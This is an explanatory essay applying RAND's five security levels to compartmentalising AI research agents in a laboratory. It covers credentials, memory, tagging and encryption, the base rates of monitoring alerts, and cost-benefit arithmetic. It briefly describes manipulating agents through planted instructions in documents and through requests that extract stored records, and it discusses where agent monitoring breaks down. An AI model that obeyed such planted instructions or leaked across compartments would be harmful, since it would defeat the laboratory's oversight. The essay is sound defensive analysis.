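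Nobody has run the same tasks with the repository closed, so it isn't clear how much the agents gained from the exchange. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They also saw duplicated work, conflicts over shared files and a proposal that gave other agents 40 seconds to object.

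## RAND's five security levels, applied to AI agents

Closing one shared service doesn't separate agents that can still use another, so a laboratory has to plan separation across all its systems, for both staff and agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what such a plan could include at five levels of strictness, though they wrote mainly with human staff in mind.

### How the framework came about

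Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their framework on 20 July 2026. It extends a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. Twenty experts contributed, ten of them in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated how feasible each kind of attack was for weak and strong attackers, and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases.

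Of the 44 attack vectors, or ways to obtain an insight, 38 come from the earlier report on weights. Most of the six new ones work because an insight can fit into a conversation or on a screen. They include reading over a researcher's shoulder, drawing information out of someone at a conference and learning it from former employees. The experts worried most about routes that involve people.

They also warned that internal research automation systems, like the code assistants discussed earlier, "might inadvertently surface compartmentalized information". Security staff at leading AI companies regarded this as a growing concern, but nobody measured how often it happens. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as an area of expertise, and the workshop took place about a year before OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in running time. None of the 44 vectors describes an agent that collects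 fragments during ordinary work, though the leaking code assistant comes closest.

### What each level should withstand

| Level | Attacker | How the laboratory separates projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | It doesn't |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Membership lists, codewords, access software and monitoring |
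| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Separate encryption keys and few shared services |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Under the framework, the laboratory decides which insights to protect and against whom. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to impose little burden and the third to cause noticeable inconvenience. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works and might need government help.

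A research agent already has access to internal systems, as an employee does, so its closest match in RAND's framework is an insider, even though an agent doing its job isn't an attacker. The framework first addresses insiders at level 3.

### Dr. Chen's question

In a fictional example from the framework, a company's training team has found a recipe that produces equally capable models with much less computation. Dr. Chen, who works on data curation, asks how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, because her team is deciding what data to prioritise. The answer might be a single sentence, for example that the saving grows until program code makes up 30% of the text.

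In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1 the company encrypts and logs its communications, but she can still open the full recipe in the training team's repository, like any other employee. At level 2 she can't open it, so her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data and leaves out the recipe.

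At level 3, the two teams have codewords, ALPINE for training and SUMMIT for data. A researcher with access to ALPINE writes the summary, and the compartment's owner approves the transfer. The summary goes through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

Level 4 requires two people to approve the transfer. The company puts a unique mark in Dr. Chen's copy and encrypts it again with SUMMIT's key. Any document she makes from it on SUMMIT's systems carries the same export restrictions. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content, two ALPINE researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. The summary is then handed over on a removable drive, with two people present.

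Dr. Chen gets much the same summary from level 2 up. The stricter levels mainly limit what someone could reach by taking over her account or her team's servers, and make a leak easier to trace.

### An agent in her place

The table retells the story with an agent, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't do. In this version, an agent on Dr. Chen's team is given her question, and each level's measures also cover the records the agent uses. The entries are an interpretation of the framework, not RAND's own requirements.

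| Level | Credentials | Memory | Code | Dashboards | Job records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One login for all agents | One store for all projects | Every repository | Every project | Everyone's jobs |
| 2 | The rights of its team | Separate only if someone asks for it | Its team's code and the common library | Its team's projects | Probably still everyone's |
| 3 | A short-lived account for one compartment | One labelled store per compartment | Repositories on the compartment's list | A restricted project | Its compartment's jobs, under codewords |
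| 4 | Keys for one compartment's data | Encrypted with the compartment's key | A separate repository | A separate tracker | A separate scheduler where possible |
| 5 | Valid only inside one facility | Never leaves the facility | On an isolated network | On the same network | On the compartment's own cluster |

At level 1 the agent could read the recipe, compare ALPINE's runs on the dashboard and save its conclusions without needing to ask anyone. A later task for a third team might then retrieve those conclusions.

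Level 2 protects less against an agent than against Dr. Chen, because it relies on people's judgement. When she asks the team lead a question, the lead shares only what the lead thinks she needs. If the agent searches for the answer, the search tool returns everything the agent has permission to read. The laboratory would have to turn its informal habits into permissions before the agent starts work.

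Level 4 rules out code assistants that send sensitive work to an outside company. A laboratory that develops its own models can run the agent on its own machines, but at level 5 every isolated facility would need a copy of the model's weights and enough GPUs to run the agent. Protecting the recipe this way would leave more sets of weights to guard, and extra copies of sensitive data are among the 44 vectors.

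The model inside the facility must also not have learned other compartments' secrets during training. Level 2 of the framework already calls for a review before anyone trains a model on sensitive insights, and for keeping the resulting model inside the same security boundary.

### Monitoring what crosses a boundary

From level 3 up, the laboratory logs every read, write and export between compartments. Software collects these entries in one place and compares them with earlier activity. Repeated copying from several compartments to a single destination must trigger an alert and a review.

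That pattern would stand out in Dr. Chen's work, but an agent might produce it while finding out why a job is slow. How much this matters depends on the amount of ordinary traffic. Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic reported on its busiest internal platform, and each opens two records from other compartments a day. The software flags 1% of the harmless reads. Ten reads a day really do take a secret where it shouldn't go, and the software catches nine of them:

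false alerts: 59,990 × 0.01 ≈ 600 a day

share of alerts that are real: 9 / (9 + 600) ≈ 1.5%

Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would occupy about 13 people full time, and they would dismiss 98 or 99 of every 100. If the laboratory confined each agent to one compartment and allowed only 200 approved transfers a day, the same software would raise about two false alerts a day. The first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT can be a useful warning only because such transfers are rare, so the laboratory should separate its agents before it relies on monitoring them.

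Approved transfers also take researchers' time. If each of 200 SUMMIT agents asked ALPINE one question a week, and a researcher needed an hour to answer it, writing the summaries would take five people working full time. SUMMIT's shared memory could store each answer so that no agent has to ask the same question again. An ALPINE agent could also draft the summaries, but a person would still have to check that none of them revealed the recipe.

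Individually harmless answers can also reveal a secret when combined. Ten agents might each ask how much the recipe saves with a different share of program code, and together the answers would show how the savings vary with that share. Monitoring only individual accounts would miss this, so monitoring should also track the total information each compartment has received.

### Tags, keys and shared services

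File tagging gives each sensitive file a label with its compartment and handling rules. At level 3, the operating system uses the label to block certain actions, such as saving the file to an unapproved folder. At level 4, the operating system also tags any new file that a program writes after reading a tagged one.

Tags can follow an agent's reading more closely than a person's. Dr. Chen could remember a number from a tagged file and type it into an untagged one the next morning. An agent's software knows exactly which records are in its context, so it can give every answer the combined tags of all of them:

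T(answer) = T(r₁) ∪ T(r₂) ∪ … ∪ T(rₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the records in the context, and T is a record's set of tags. The rule is cautious because the software can't determine which records the model used. An agent that has read files from five compartments will produce answers with five tags, even if it is only correcting a spelling mistake, and there may be nowhere it is allowed to save them. Starting a new session for each task clears the tags along with the context. The tags also have to stay attached to each request sent to the server that runs the model, which may handle requests from many compartments at once.

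With separate encryption keys, a SUMMIT agent can't read ALPINE's files without ALPINE's key, even if an administrator accidentally gives it permission to open them. But keys protect only stored data, so they don't help once an authorised agent has the decrypted text in its context, and they don't hide how many GPUs ALPINE is using.

The framework does not call for reducing shared databases, file systems and services until level 4. A laboratory could therefore meet level 3, with formal compartments and monitoring, and still have a package repository like the one OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Level 3 does include network segmentation, but machines in every segment may need to install packages. It makes sense to deal with shared services earlier for agents.

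### Where agents fit the framework better than people

Level 5 bars staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. People who move between compartments may also have to spend a cooling-off period away from sensitive work, during which their knowledge becomes less current.

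A laboratory can start one copy of an agent for ALPINE and another for SUMMIT, each with an empty memory. To reassign an agent, it deletes the old copy's notes and starts a new copy. A cooling-off period wouldn't help, because a stored note is as precise after six months as on the first day. A laboratory could therefore apply the staffing rule from level 5 to its agents while its researchers work at level 2 or 3.

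A temporary agent could even answer Dr. Chen's question without showing either team the other's work. The framework includes a related measure at level 3, in which software assembles the sensitive parts of a job only when it runs and then removes access to them. An agent could work in the same way:

1. The laboratory starts a new agent with an empty memory and gives it temporary access to ALPINE's recipe and SUMMIT's data.
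2. The agent trains several small models on different mixtures of data.
3. A reviewer checks the resulting efficiency curve and releases only that to Dr. Chen.
4. The laboratory deletes the agent's context, notes and working files.

Unlike an employee, an agent can study both secrets for a week and then forget them on request. But the laboratory has reasons to keep a transcript of the agent's work. OpenAI, for instance, has extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions since July. A transcript of this task would contain both secrets, and an archive of all such transcripts would combine more compartments than any single agent did. The archive would need protection at least as strict as its most sensitive compartment requires.

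### Where they fit it worse

Many of the framework's measures work by influencing people. Employees sign confidentiality agreements for each compartment, report personal relationships and know that security staff may check their desks. An agent has no career to lose and nobody can bribe or seduce it, but someone can manipulate it by planting instructions in a document it reads. People can also word requests to make an agent repeat its stored records, much as they use conversational tricks on researchers at conferences.

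Behavioural monitoring is also harder with agents. The software learns what is normal for each account and reports new access routes or sudden increases in reading. Dr. Chen's habits probably change slowly, but an agent may read 20 files for one task and 5,000 for the next. Comparing an agent with others doing the same kind of task would work better than comparing it with its own past activity.

Level 4 also uses canary traps, which give each recipient a slightly different version of a secret so that a leaked copy shows who leaked it. People may not notice a small change in a recipe, but an agent would run the recipe as written. If every agent had a slightly different learning rate, their experiments would be harder to compare.

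A more basic problem with restricting what an agent can read is that it may leave the agent unable to do its job well. In Fortune (2026), an interviewee named Harding calls AI helpers "kind of a Catch-22", because they know too much if they get enough information and can't do their job without it. According to Fortune, the problem is worse at intelligence agencies, which depend on need-to-know rules. Dr. Chen's agent has a mild version of the problem. With only the summary, it can choose a mixture of data, but it can't find out why the saving levels off at 30% code, and the reason might have suggested a better recipe.

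### Is the protection worth the delay?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts disagreed strongly about measures that would slow research or restrict collaboration. Most on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular organisation. They were similarly split over physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered these essential against states, while some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

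The argument for strict protection is that a leak could give away a lot. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained a year's worth of insights could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computation. A rival can also use a stolen technique in every later model, whereas stealing weights provides only one model.

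The argument against this is that it delays the laboratory's work every year, whether or not anyone tries to steal anything. Other researchers may also discover the technique independently within months, and a thief without enough computing power or skilled engineers may gain little from stealing it.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides would part. Let s be the share of a year's progress that the laboratory loses to the security measures, L the number of years of progress that a leak would hand to its main rival, and Δp the amount by which the measures reduce the yearly chance of such a leak. If the laboratory cares only about its lead over that rival, the measures pay off when

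Δp × L > s

If security measures slow research by 10% and a leak is worth a full year of progress, the measures must reduce the yearly chance of a leak by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the leak is worth only three months, they must reduce it by more than 40 points, which few measures could achieve. The formula leaves out the harm that others could do with a dangerous capability, and including it would favour stricter protection.

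Separating only the agents should cause less delay than separating everyone. In the experiments on agents' memory, agents that started each task without notes had nearly caught up with the others by the deadline. If separating the agents slowed a laboratory by 2%, it would have to reduce the chance of a leak worth a year by at least 2 percentage points to justify the delay. But it would also reduce that chance by less than separating everyone would, because an insight can leak in many ways besides agents collecting fragments.

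### What OpenAI reportedly does

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could access only projects they were specifically cleared for, a practice called information tenting. Team members working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

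The accounts emphasize different reasons for the changes. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) links their faster pace to a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January of that year. The Decoder reports that OpenAI told the newspaper the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a particular incident. Both could be true, since OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the effort began in 2024, before DeepSeek's release. All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report and its unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another.

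Codenames and clearance for individual projects resemble level 3. But level 3 also requires software to enforce the boundaries and monitor what crosses them, and the accounts don't mention either. If the tents depended mainly on employees keeping quiet, they would be closer to level 2. French-Owen's description of OpenAI's single large repository suggests that people in different tents could still share a lot of code.

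The tenting rules concern employees. OpenAI's closest public description of a rule for agents covers its internal data assistant, which can query only the tables its current user may open. If tents worked the same way, an agent would inherit its user's clearances. A researcher with access to two tents could then bring material from both into a single session, unless OpenAI limited each session to one tent.
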